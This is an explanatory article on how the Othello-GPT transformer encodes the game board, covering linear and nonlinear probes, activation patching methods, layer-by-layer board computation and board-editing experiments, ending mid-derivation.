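# Where Transformers Store the State of a Game Board: Evidence from Activation Patching

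## Board-game transformers, probes and activation patching

A transformer is the type of neural network behind current language models. It takes in a sequence of symbols, or tokens, and predicts the next one. Researchers have trained small transformers only on lists of moves from board games, with one token per move, and found that these networks come to encode the position on the board. Othello-GPT is the best-known example. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) built it for *Emergent World Representations* to study a dispute over whether language models only memorise "surface statistics", meaning long lists of correlations between symbols, or also form a model of the process that produces the symbols.

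Board games suit this dispute because the process is fully known. A short program can turn any list of moves into the exact board and set of legal next moves, so researchers can compare a network's internal numbers and predictions with the truth. It is harder to find out where the network stores the board and whether its predictions depend on it. To do this, researchers overwrite some of the internal numbers partway through a computation, let it finish, and check which board the predicted moves now fit.

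### Othello

In Othello, two players, Black and White, place discs on an eight-by-eight board. Four discs, two of each colour, occupy the centre at the start, and Black moves first. World Othello's *Official rules for the game Othello* require every move to outflank at least one opposing disc. A move outflanks opposing discs when they form an unbroken line along a row, column or diagonal, with the new disc at one end and an older disc of the same colour at the other. The player then flips all the outflanked discs to their own colour. A player who cannot outflank any discs forfeits the turn.

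This example uses letters for rows and numbers for columns, as Li and colleagues do. If Black has a disc on G2, White has discs on G3, G4 and G5, and G6 is empty, Black can play G6 and turn the three white discs black. The move changes the disc on G3, three squares away. Along a full row, a move can turn a disc up to six squares away, and one move can turn discs in several directions at once.

The opening moves of a real game show why this makes the board hard to track. In the starting position that Li and colleagues use, Black holds D4 and E5 and White holds D5 and E4. Black opens with C5, which outflanks the white disc on D5 and turns it black. White answers with C6, which completes the diagonal C6, D5, E4 and turns D5 white again. D5 has changed colour twice in two moves, though neither move names it. A reader can tell whether a square is empty by looking for its name in the list of moves,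 but generally has to replay the game to learn its colour.

*MetaOthello* (2026), a framework for games of this family, splits the rules into a starting board, an update rule and a validation rule. The update rule $U$ takes a move and a board and gives the next board, $B_k = U(m_k, B_{k-1})$. The validation rule $V$ takes a board and gives the set of legal next moves, $V(B_k)$. A board state records which squares are empty and which piece is on each of the others after a given sequence of moves. Since $V$ needs only the board and the player to move, a network that had computed the board state could predict legal moves without using the list of moves again, but whether trained networks do this has to be tested by experiment.

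### Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT has a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, where no one plays, and it has no token for a forfeited turn. The network has 8 layers, each with 8 attention heads (the parts that move information between positions in the sequence), and its internal vectors have 512 dimensions. Li and colleagues started it from random weights, so it had no built-in information that a board exists or that C4 lies below B4.

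They trained it to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. On games held back from training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A second version, trained on about 112,000 championship games, had an error rate of 5.17%. To test for memorisation, they trained another copy on data without any game that opens with C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on sequences it could not have memorised was still only 0.02%.

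Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) point out in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that randomly played training games favour no legal move over another, so the task involves no strategy. The best prediction gives every legal move equal probability and illegal moves none. One can therefore read the network's output as a list of moves and ask which board position would make those moves legal.

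A network's activations are the numbers it computes on the way to its output. Li and colleagues picture Othello-GPT's activations as a grid, with one column for each move in the input and one row for each layer. Each cell holds a vector of 512 numbers. After 20 moves, the grid has 160 cells.

The vectors in a column are successive states of one running total. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced the now usual name for it, the residual stream. It starts as a learned vector for the move at that position. Each layer then computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, first through its attention heads and then through a small feed-forward network, or MLP, which works on one position at a time. Write $x_t^l$ for the stream at position $t$ after layer $l$, counting layers from 1. Leaving out some rescaling, one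 layer does this:

$$u_t^l = x_t^{l-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{8} \mathrm{Att}_h^l\big(x_{\le t}^{l-1}\big), \qquad x_t^l = u_t^l + \mathrm{MLP}^l\big(u_t^l\big)$$

Because layers only add, whatever an early layer writes stays in the stream until a later layer adds something that cancels it.

The subscript $\le t$ expresses causal attention, meaning that the heads at position $t$ can draw only on that position and earlier ones. The prediction comes only from the cell in the last column after layer 8. A final linear map, the unembedding, turns this cell's vector into 60 raw scores called logits, one per square, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

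This layout matters for any experiment that overwrites activations. If someone replaces the layer 5 vector in the last column after 20 moves, layers 6 to 8 in that column will compute from the replacement. But their attention heads also draw on the 19 earlier columns, which still hold vectors from the original game, and can bring information about the old board back into the last column.

### Reading the board with a probe

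To find out whether an activation vector contains the board state, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes the vector as input and gives its best guess for each square. They leave the network itself unchanged. A linear probe multiplies the vector by a matrix of learned weights and turns the resulting three scores for each square into probabilities. A nonlinear probe inserts a hidden layer:

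$$p_{\text{lin}}(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx), \qquad p_{\text{nonlin}}(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2 x)\big)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and that step lets the second probe pick up patterns that no weighted sum can express.

The three labels can be black, white and empty, as in Li and colleagues' probes. Nanda and colleagues instead used mine, yours and empty, relative to the player about to move, so a black disc is "mine" on Black's turn and "yours" on White's. Linear probes do well only with the relative labels.

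A successful probe may have computed the board state itself rather than read it from the network's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews evidence that probes extract a good deal even from networks with random weights, and that nonlinear probes can score well by memorising their training data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this objection to the first Othello-GPT study, whose nonlinear probe may have computed the board from traces of the moves. Linear probes are less open to the objection because they can compute so little. For both kinds of probe, it helps to compare the results with those from probes on an untrained network.

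The other objection is that even a perfect probe can't show whether any later layer uses the information it detects. The researcher trains the probe after the network is finished and without reference to what the network does next, so the probe's accuracy shows only that the information is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of "leftover" information from earlier processing, which stays in the activations although no later layer uses it.

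Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a transformer that counts objects in an image. They compared how well probes could read the count at each layer with whether overwriting the vectors there changed the network's answer. In the last layers, probes read the count from the vectors at the objects' locations with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those vectors had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, probes read the count poorly from the same locations, but replacing the vectors could change the answer from one object to two. Someone looking for the count with probes alone would have picked the wrong layers, and the same could be true for the state of a board.

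### Activation patching

The remedy is to change the activations and see whether the output follows. Activation patching does this with activations from a second input. Call the run whose activations get overwritten the receiving run, and the input that supplies the replacement the donor. The procedure, much as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set it out, has six steps:

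1. Run the network on the donor input.
2. Store the activations of interest, for instance the vector at layer 5 in the last column.
3. Start a run on the receiving input.
4. At the chosen layer and position, overwrite the activation with the stored one.
5. Let the remaining layers compute as usual from the changed state.
6. Compare the output with those of the two unpatched runs.

Activation patching grew out of causal mediation analysis, which Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues applied to gender bias in language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020). It overlaps almost entirely with causal tracing and with interchange interventions, which *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines formally.

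To put a number on the comparison, choose some quantity $M$ that the output determines. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend a logit difference, the logit of the donor's answer minus that of the receiving input's answer, and rescale the effect so that it usually falls between 0 and 1:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{receiving}}}{M_{\text{donor}} - M_{\text{receiving}}}$$

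In Othello, $M$ could be the logit of a move that is legal only on the donor's board minus the logit of a move that is legal only on the receiving board. If this difference is +4 in the donor run, −4 in the receiving run and +2 after patching, then patching recovers 6 of the 8 points between the two runs, an effect of 0.75. Logits make a better scale than probabilities because a logit is roughly the sum of the layers' contributions. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

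The formula can give false positives. If a patch breaks the computation so that all moves receive the same logit, $M$ is 0 and the effect is 4/8, or 0.5, which looks like half a success. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this problem and advise checking the individual logits as well. For board experiments, it is safer to score the whole set of predicted moves.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) patched activations between chess positions that differ in a single square or piece. They used such similar pairs because nearly every activation would differ between unrelated positions, and a patch would then reveal little about any particular mechanism.

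The effect of patching also depends on its direction. Heimersheim and Nanda consider two components that feed a third. If the third needs both, breaking either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one in a broken run does not repair it. If either one is enough, breaking only one has no effect, but restoring one repairs the behaviour. A network that held two usable copies of the board might therefore behave the same after one was replaced, so the lack of an effect would not show that the replaced vector held no copy of the board.

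Patching components separately can also miss effects that depend on changing them in combination. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, consider a component A that feeds a component B. Patching A lets B recompute from the new value, and patching B leaves A as it was, so neither run changes A while setting B independently. They screened 185 runs on three language models, and in 171 of them the interaction between components was more than ten times as visible (in mean square) when they patched both together. This is not always a problem in practice. In one well-studied circuit of GPT-2 small, they ran the missing combinations, and B's effect typically changed by less than 3%.

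Several of the Othello experiments differ from the six steps in that they have no donor run. Instead, the researcher calculates the replacement vector, usually from a probe, so that it encodes a chosen board. This kind of edit can target a single square, which few pairs of real games allow, but the resulting vector may be out of distribution, meaning unlike anything the network produced in training.

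### Scoring a prediction against a changed board

To score an intervention meant to change the network's stored board from $B$ to $B'$, Li and colleagues, and later Nanda and colleagues, take the $N$ moves with the highest predicted probability, where $N$ is the number of legal moves on $B'$. They add the number of these moves that are illegal on $B'$ (false positives) to the number of legal moves missing from them (false negatives). Both sets contain $N$ moves, so the two counts are always equal, and each illegal move in the top $N$ adds 2 to the total error.

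In the game that began with C5 and C6, Black now holds C5, D4 and E5, White holds C6, D5 and E4, and Black is to move. If the disc on C6 is changed to black, C7 is no longer legal, because that move depended on outflanking C6. F3 becomes legal, because the white discs on D5 and E4 now lie between it and a black disc. Black's other three legal moves do not depend on C6.

| Black's move | Legal on the real board $B$ | Legal on the changed board $B'$ |
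|---|---|---|
| C7 | yes | no |
| D6 | yes | yes |
| E3 | yes | yes |
| F3 | no | yes |
| F4 | yes | yes |

No game can reach $B'$, because White has just played C6 and the disc there cannot already be black. Li and colleagues included 1,000 cases with unreachable boards as a deliberately hard test, alongside 1,000 with reachable ones.

Without any intervention, the network's top four moves are C7, D6, E3 and F4. Three of them are legal on $B'$, so the error is 2, one false positive and one false negative. Without a baseline, a reader could mistake three legal moves out of four for evidence of a successful edit. The no-intervention baseline therefore scores the unedited predictions against the changed board. Li and colleagues' baselines were 2.68 errors per case for reachable boards and 2.59 for unreachable ones, or only about 1.3 misplaced moves per case. An intervention succeeds to the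 extent that it brings the error well below this baseline.

The count uses only the ranking of the moves, so it can fail to detect when the network's predictions mix two boards. Suppose that after an edit, the network gives each of the five moves in the table a probability of about one fifth. If C7 ranks just below the other four, the error is 0, the same as for a perfect edit. If it ranks just above one of them, the error is 2, the same as for no edit.

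A second measure adds up the probability that the network gives to moves that are illegal on the changed board:

$$P_{\text{illegal}} = \sum_{m \notin V(B')} p(m)$$

The unedited network, with a quarter of its probability on each of its four moves, scores 25% on this measure because of C7. The mixture scores only slightly better, at about 20%, and a fully successful edit would score close to zero. This measure also misses some failures. A network that put all its probability on D6 would score zero while failing to predict the other three legal moves. A coherent prediction, one that fits the legal moves of a single board, must put little probability on illegal moves and rank every legal move near the top.

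## How Othello-GPT builds the board layer by layer

Whether a patch can replace the board depends on how much of the board the network has computed by the patched layer. If a patch overwrites an unfinished board at layer 2, layers 3 to 8 still have to compute the rest. Probes trained separately on each layer show how much of the board the network has computed by that layer.

The table gives the percentage of squares that each of three kinds of probe mislabels. The black/white/empty figures come from Li and colleagues, and the mine/yours/empty figures come from Nanda and colleagues.

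| Layer | Linear, black/white/empty | Nonlinear, black/white/empty | Linear, mine/yours/empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9 | 11.3 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 20.5 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 20.4 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 20.6 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 21.1 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 21.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 22.2 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 23.1 | 4.6 | 0.5 |

The linear black/white probe's error never falls below 20%, and it rises after layer 3. On a network with random weights, the same kind of probe gets 27 to 29% of squares wrong, so training the network lowers the error by only 5 to 7 points. The nonlinear probe's error falls from 11.3% to 1.7%. On the random network it stays near 26%, which is good evidence that the probe is not just computing the board on its own. On the network trained on championship games, the nonlinear probe's error never drops below 9.4%.

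A linear probe that labels each square mine, yours or empty classifies 90.9% of squares correctly after one layer and 99.6% after seven. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-layer network and matched the original's accuracy to within 0.1 percentage points at every layer. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the original network again and found accuracy of 99.4 to 99.5% over layers 6 to 8. Probe accuracy therefore gives no reason to patch one of the last three layers rather than another.

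### Why relative labels make the board linear

The disc on E5 is black from the start of the game until White flips it, but its relative label switches between "mine" and "yours" every turn. These labels are opposite signals in the activations, and a linear probe for "black" would have to produce the same output for both.

Write $r$ for the relative label (+1 for mine, −1 for yours) and $p$ for the player to move (+1 for Black, −1 for White). The colour of the disc is then their product:

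$$c = r \cdot p, \qquad c = +1 \text{ for black}, \quad c = -1 \text{ for white}$$

A disc is black if $r$ and $p$ are both +1 or both −1, and white if they differ. No weighted sum of $r$ and $p$ can separate these cases, but a probe with a hidden layer can. This explains why Li and colleagues found the board with a nonlinear probe but not with a linear one. The linear black/white probe mostly recovers information that does not depend on whose turn it is, such as whether a square is empty.

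Hazineh and colleagues point out that the relative labels suit the task. The network predicts moves for Black and White alternately, and whether a move is legal depends only on where the mover's and the opponent's discs are. With relative labels, the network can use one set of computations for both players instead of the two versions of each computation it would need with black and white labels.

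### How much of the score requires flips

Much of the board is easy to guess, so an accuracy of 90% is less impressive than it sounds. Nearly half the squares are empty on average, and many discs still have the colour they had when a player placed them. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) measured the accuracy of such guesses by training classifiers on summaries of the move list, without using Othello-GPT, and called the result a floor. For each square, the most detailed summary records whether a player has placed a disc there, which player did and how long ago. It describes the board as it would look if no one ever flipped a disc.

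Always answering "empty" gives 46% accuracy. The classifier with the richest summary reaches 80% for black/white/empty and 81% for mine/yours/empty, though only about 65% on the occupied squares. Garg then expressed each probe's accuracy as a share of the distance between this floor and a ceiling:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{probe accuracy} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

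The ceiling is 100% because the moves fully determine the board, so the share measures how much of the effect of flips a probe recovers. Garg's linear black/white probe scored 74.5%, which is below the floor, so disc placement alone can account for its accuracy. Even the best linear black/white probe in the table above, at 79.6%, is only about level with the floor. The nonlinear black/white probe scored 89%, a share of 45%, and the linear mine/yours probe scored 98.6%, a share of 92%. These shares are probably somewhat too low, because Garg trained on fewer positions than the earlier studies.

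Comparing the mine/yours column of the table with the 81% floor gives a rough idea of when the flips get computed. At layer 1, the probe covers about 52% of the distance from the floor to 100% accuracy. This rises to 73% at layer 2, 91% at layer 4 and 98% at layer 7. These figures mix two studies with different test games, and the floor would be higher if the summary included guesses at likely flips. Still, the figures suggest that a patch at layer 1 or 2 replaces a board with many of its flips missing.

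### Which squares are empty

Working out which squares are empty is the easy part, because an occupied square never becomes empty again. The network only has to collect the moves so far into one vector, which attention does in the first layer.

Before the first attention heads act, the vector in the last column depends only on the latest move and its place in the sequence. A probe on this vector distinguishes empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy. After the heads add their output, but before the first MLP acts, the accuracy is 98.9%.

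Nanda and colleagues traced this jump to the weights. They multiplied the embedding of each move by the matrices that a first-layer head uses to copy information between positions, then compared the result with the probe's direction for "this square is empty". The average cosine similarity over the 60 squares was −0.862, where −1 means exactly opposite directions. The heads thus send all later positions a signal that the square has been played, and the probe's "empty" direction is nearly the opposite of that signal.

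The researchers also checked the result on activations. For the move A4, they took 4,569 partial games that contained it and made a second set by replacing A4 with another move that kept the game legal. Then they measured how much each first-layer head changed the probe's probability that A4 was empty. The effect depended on who had played A4, because some heads carry only one player's moves.

This broadcast limits what a patch can do. An early patch in the last column can remove the record that someone played A4, but later heads can copy it again from the A4 token's own column.

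### Whose disc is on each square

At each position, many heads attend to every second earlier move, so they pick up only the moves of the player about to move or only those of the opponent. Nanda and colleagues list two first-layer heads for "my" moves and three for "yours". Together, such heads can give the network roughly the information in Garg's floor, namely who placed each disc. The probe's 90.9% after layer 1 is well above that floor, so the first layer probably already computes some of the flips.

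Hazineh and colleagues classified every attention head in their network. Heads that attend to one player's moves make up 62.5% of layer 1, nearly all of layers 3 and 4, and about 87% of layers 5 and 6. Their share falls to 22% in layer 7 and 27% in layer 8, where many heads attend to the first move of the game or the most recent ones. Heads in later layers also attend less far back in the game. Hazineh and colleagues take this as a sign that the board is largely final from about layer 5.

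Counting alternate moves fails to show whose turn it is after an unmarked forfeit, because the same player then moves twice in a row. In Garg's tests, the network's top prediction was legal in 99.94% of all positions but in 98.67% of those after a forfeit.

#### Why the network cannot replay the game

A transformer can't find the colours by replaying a long game move by move. The finished board after move 19 exists only near the top of column 19. Attention in column 20 can copy it only into a higher layer, leaving few or no layers to work out what move 20 flips. Nanda and colleagues note that a full replay would need one layer for each move in the longest game. That would be 60 layers, and Othello-GPT has 8. At every layer, each column therefore has to work from unfinished versions of the earlier boards.

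One signal in the columns marks the discs that the latest move flipped. In the previous section's game, it would mark D5 after the moves C5 and C6. Few squares flip on any turn, so Nanda and colleagues scored their probe for this signal with F1, which penalises both missed flips and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. The score rises from 74.8 at layer 1 to 94.8 at layer 4 and 97.1 at layer 6, then falls slightly to 96.3 at layer 8. Subtracting the signal from the activations changes which moves the network predicts.

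They had not expected the network to encode flipped discs, because these are the difference between two successive boards and look like part of a replay that the network cannot carry out. The network probably uses this encoding to copy colours from one column to another.

#### Copying colours from earlier positions

The heads that follow one player appear to copy each disc's colour from earlier columns. They give more weight to recent columns than to distant ones, and more to columns where the disc flipped than to those where it did not. As a result, the copied colour is usually the one the disc took when it last changed.

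Suppose that after C5 and C6 the next three moves don't flip D5. In column 5, D5 should then still have the colour White gave it in column 2. Column 1 also has a flip signal for D5, from Black's opening move, but column 2 is closer and outweighs it. The disc's label still has to change, because it depends on whose turn it is. A white disc is "yours" in column 2, where Black is about to move, and "mine" in column 5, where White is about to move. A head that attends an odd number of moves back must therefore swap the two labels, while a head that attends an even number back can copy them unchanged. Each of these heads attends to only every second move, so it can apply the same treatment to everything it copies.

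This only approximates what the heads do. A reconstruction of the attention layers' output from the flipped, mine and yours signals, plus an average activation, matched the real output's colour on about 82% of occupied squares, and on up to 97% at some layers and positions.

This copying is one way unpatched columns can bring back the old board. After a patch at layer 3, the heads in layers 4 to 6 still copy colours from those columns, but far fewer of these heads run after a patch at layer 6.

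#### Narrow rules in the MLPs

Copying misses the discs that the latest move flipped. Neurons in the MLPs supply many of these changes, apparently by detecting particular arrangements of discs. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) cites a neuron in layer 2 that earlier work had identified. It responds when A4 is the latest move and B4 and C4 are occupied, and it shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".

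The rule is a good guess but not always right. Squares A4 to D4 lie in one column, and a move on the edge with two occupied squares beside it has often outflanked a line of discs in that column. But the player may have outflanked discs along a diagonal or the edge instead, and then nothing in the column flips. The neuron then pushes the stored board toward the wrong state, and other components have to correct it.

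Probes find only what a researcher has labelled. He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a method that needs no labels. They trained a smaller Othello network, with 6 layers and 128 dimensions, and broke the output of each attention layer and MLP into a sparse sum of learned directions, or features. In layer 1 they found many features for the current move, some of which also specify a flip. One is active when the latest move is C1 and flips the disc to its right. Features for the state of particular squares appear in layers 2 to 5. Othello-GPT has the same order, with moves first and the board in the middle layers.

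### From the board to the legal moves

After computing the board state, the network has to find the legal moves, and it also does this with neurons that respond to particular patterns. For example, a player can move to C1 if C1 is empty, D2 holds an opponent's piece and E3 holds one of the player's own. A neuron that responds to this combination can raise the logit of C1.

Singh and colleagues searched for such neurons automatically. They trained a decision tree for each neuron, using a short series of yes-or-no questions to predict the neuron's activity. The questions could be about the state of any square, the latest move or the discs it flipped. Trees with at most four questions in a row explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 6. Rule-like neurons are most common in layers 6 and 7.

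Singh and colleagues then replaced the well-explained neurons with the outputs of their trees, and the network's accuracy stayed high. Accuracy dropped sharply when they instead removed these neurons or fixed them at their average activity, especially in layers 6 and 7. The trees therefore capture most of what these neurons contribute to the predictions.

Singh and colleagues got a more mixed result from a finer test. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two patterns that would each make a move there legal, and switched off the neurons that their trees assigned to one of the patterns. The move's logit fell by 1.61 on average in positions where the move depended on this pattern, and by 0.72 in control positions, where the other pattern made it legal. The neurons are therefore fairly specific, but switching them off usually did not suppress the move strongly. Its probability fell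 below a tenth of its original value in only 29% of the cases where the move depended on the pattern, against 9% of the control cases. They conclude that the network has other ways of predicting these moves that their method misses.

If layers 6 and 7 turn the board state into move predictions, a patch at layer 8 comes too late. Probes can still read the board easily there, but the network has largely finished using it. Hazineh and colleagues suggest this is why their edits had no effect at the last two layers despite near-perfect probe accuracy.

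### Shortcuts late in the game

If the network always derived its moves from the board, the correct board should appear at an earlier layer than the correct moves. To test this at each stage of the game, Nanda and colleagues looked for the earliest layer at which the probe classified all 64 squares correctly. They also applied the unembedding, which normally acts only after layer 8, to every layer and looked for the earliest one at which the top $N$ moves were exactly the $N$ legal ones.

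For most of the first half of the game, the correct board appears in an earlier layer than the correct moves. In the opening few moves, both sometimes appear in layer 1, perhaps because the network has memorised the small number of possible openings. From about move 30, the network starts to get the moves right before the board, and this becomes more common as the game goes on. Positions in which no layer gives a fully correct board also become more common.

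The comparison somewhat favors the moves, since getting all 64 squares right is hard and many squares do not affect any legal move. Nanda and colleagues therefore tried two easier tests. One required only 90% of the squares to be right, and the other required only the squares that make each legal move playable. The moves still often came before the board in late games.

Late positions allow shortcuts because few squares are empty and each empty square is more likely to be a legal move. If five of six empty squares are legal, a network that ranks all six above the other squares will have at most one illegal move in its top five. The network has information about which squares are empty after the first attention layer, and a little more information about neighbouring discs might be enough to exclude the illegal one. Hazineh and colleagues also suggest that the network may fall back on "surface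 statistics" when few continuations remain.

The network may leave the board unfinished because it has a shortcut, or it may have learned the shortcut because tracking the board through so many flips is difficult. Either way, the board still has some influence, since editing it after move 30 changes the predictions. Nanda and colleagues propose that several circuits contribute to each prediction, or that early layers make a rough guess which later layers refine using the board. A guess that never depended on the board may therefore weaken the effect of a patch that replaces the board in a late position.

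### One stored board or many overlapping rules

Some researchers have described Othello-GPT as a "bag of heuristics" because its rules are narrow. On this account, the model works out the board by adding up the outputs of many separate rules, each of which covers a few squares and is usually right, rather than by applying a general procedure for flipping discs.

The board's changes between layers fit this account. The probability that a probe assigns to "yours" for a given square often rises in one layer and falls in the next before it settles, as one would expect if later rules correct the mistakes of earlier ones. Such rules would also suit a network with only 8 layers, since they can work from a partly computed board. But one direct test mostly failed to support the account. It kept only the neurons that seemed to implement the flips needed for a given move and fixed the rest at their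 average activity. The network then computed the flips no better than with all the neurons fixed, except in later layers, where the test left many neurons in place. The rules may be spread over groups of neurons, or the criteria for picking neurons may have been poor. No one has excluded a more general algorithm that operates alongside the rules.

Much of the apparent conflict disappears if we separate how the network computes the board from what later layers read. Thousands of unreliable rules could write to a single stored board, and the neurons in layers 6 and 7 could then all read from it. *MetaOthello*'s division of the game into an update rule and a validation rule would still describe the network, with a messy approximation in place of each rule. The late-game shortcuts are a more serious problem for the idea of a stored board, because they bypass the board. *What Does it Mean for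 a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) allows for such mixtures, because its definition includes world models that hold only approximately and explain only part of a network's behaviour. It gives Othello-GPT as an example.

Singh and colleagues looked for a second copy of the board in layer 6. They trained a linear probe there, which reached 99.4% accuracy, then removed the two directions it used for each square from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe should have found any other linear copy, but its accuracy was 33%, no better than picking one of the three labels at random. Always answering "empty" would score higher, about 46% on ordinary positions, so either the score weights the three labels equally or the new probe trained badly. The test also doesn't rule out a nonlinear copy or a copy in another layer, and it leaves the boards in earlier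 columns untouched. Within these limits, it suggests that overwriting the probe's directions at layer 6 changes the only easily readable board in that vector.

Nanda and colleagues compared their probes across layers and found that the directions also stay similar. Later layers therefore seem to refine the board without changing its format.

#### Separating squares from colours

An ordinary linear probe has 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and 3 labels, and treats them as unrelated. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether they share any structure. Their probe learns one vector $r_s$ for each square and one vector $f_c$ for each label. A linear map $M$ turns the activation $x$ into a matrix, and the score for label $c$ on square $s$ combines all three:

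$$\text{score}(s, c) = r_s^{\top}\, M(x)\, f_c$$

This probe uses 52 dimensions for squares and 2 for labels, and it reaches 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear probe. Cao and colleagues replicated it at layer 6 and got 99.2%, compared with 99.4% for the linear version. Two dimensions are enough for the three labels because one axis separates empty from occupied squares and the other separates "mine" from "yours".

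When Lee and colleagues compressed the linear probe to about the same size with a standard method that ignores squares and labels, its accuracy fell to 85%, so compression alone does not explain the saving. They also found that about 60% of the learned square vectors closest to a given square's vector belong to squares that touch it. Distance in rows and columns explains 54% of the variation in similarity between pairs of squares. It explains only 24% for a control probe trained on random codes for the same boards, so the statistics of Othello positions account for only part of the pattern.

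Lee and colleagues do not claim that Othello-GPT stores squares and colours separately. With 64 dimensions for squares, their probe would be the linear probe rewritten, and the version with fewer dimensions shows only that describing squares and colours separately fits well. But the overlap between neighbouring squares could matter to anyone who wants to edit a single square. If the network's own directions for nearby squares overlap, pushing an activation towards "D4 is mine" would also tend to change how the network represents the squares around D4.

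## Changing one square of the stored board

If Othello-GPT predicts moves from a stored board, changing one square of that board should change its predictions only for moves whose legality depends on that square. Li and colleagues tested this by adjusting the vector in the last column until their nonlinear probe decoded the board they wanted.

### Editing by gradient descent

Take the game that began with C5 and C6, where White has just played C6 and Black is to move. To turn the stored disc on C6 black, the procedure is:

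1. Run the network as usual up to a chosen starting layer.
2. Apply that layer's probe to the vector in the last column. It reports a white disc on C6.
3. Change the vector in small steps until the probe reports a black disc.
4. Let the next layer compute from the changed vector.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with each later layer's own probe, up to and including layer 8, then read off the predictions.

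Step 3 uses gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, but here the probe's weights stay fixed and the activation changes:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(p_\theta(x),\, B'\big)}{\partial x}$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, $p_\theta(x)$ is the probe's output, $B'$ is the desired board and $\alpha$ is the step size. The cross-entropy loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is large when the probe gives the desired label a low probability. In the main experiment, the loss includes only the target square.

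Editing five layers, starting at layer 4, gave the best results. The error fell from 2.68 to 0.12 on 1,000 reachable boards and from 2.59 to 0.06 on 1,000 unreachable ones. Each misplaced move counts twice, so the edited network misplaced about six moves per 100 reachable boards and three per 100 unreachable ones.

The unreachable boards make it hard to explain the result by memorisation, because a network that had only memorised which moves follow which positions would have nothing stored for a board that no game can produce. But the test is less extreme than it sounds. Each case changes only one square, and each neuron that turns the board into moves depends on only a few squares, so the lines on an unreachable board can still all resemble those in training.

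The error count can miss a mixture of two boards, but Li and colleagues also used KL divergence, a standard measure, to compare the predicted probabilities with an even split over the changed board's legal moves. The results followed a similar pattern.

The edit fails if it starts at too early or too late a layer. If it starts too early, it changes layers where the board is still unreliable. If it starts too late, the probes decode the new board but the predictions don't change to match, because too few layers remain to compute moves from it. This second failure is evidence that gradient descent doesn't just raise the logits of the right moves directly, without going through the board. If it did, editing only the last layers should work well.

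#### Which squares matter for a move

The same edit can show which squares a prediction depends on. Li and colleagues changed each square in turn, recorded how far the probability of one chosen move fell, and coloured the board accordingly to make a "latent saliency map". In the network trained on random games, the squares with large effects were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares also mattered, as expected if its predictions reflect strategy.

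A square can help make a move legal and still show no effect when it is changed. If a move outflanks discs along two lines, breaking one line leaves the move legal, so the move's probability should not fall. When a move flips several discs along one line, only the first stands out on the maps, because changing the colour of one of the others still leaves a disc to outflank.

#### A disc that changes back

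Li and colleagues repeat the edit at successive layers because a single edit may not last. In their example, they changed the disc on C4 to black at layer 5, but the probe's reading at layer 6, before they edited that layer's output, was the disc's original colour. They repeated the edit there and at later layers, and eventually the disc stayed black.

Since layers only add to the residual stream, layer 6 presumably added enough of the old colour to outweigh the edit. But each layer has its own probe, and gradient descent may have found a change that altered the layer 5 probe's prediction without fully changing the information later layers use. In that case, some of the apparent correction would come from the editing method.

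### Adding a probe direction

This worry applies to gradient descent generally. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, argued that such a powerful method can easily push a network far from its normal operation, and that a researcher who understands a representation should be able to change it by simpler means. The linear mine/yours/empty probe made this possible. Nanda and colleagues replaced the series of gradient steps with one addition at each layer:

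$$x' \leftarrow x + \alpha\, w_{s,c}$$

Here $w_{s,c}$ is the probe's direction for label $c$ on square $s$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. They add the "D4 is mine" direction to turn an opponent's disc on D4 into one's own, or the "D4 is empty" direction to erase the disc.

This edit is close to gradient descent on a linear probe. If the probe currently gives label $k$ the probability $p_k$, one gradient step changes the vector to

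$$x' = x + \alpha\Big(w_{s,c} - \sum_k p_k\, w_{s,k}\Big)$$

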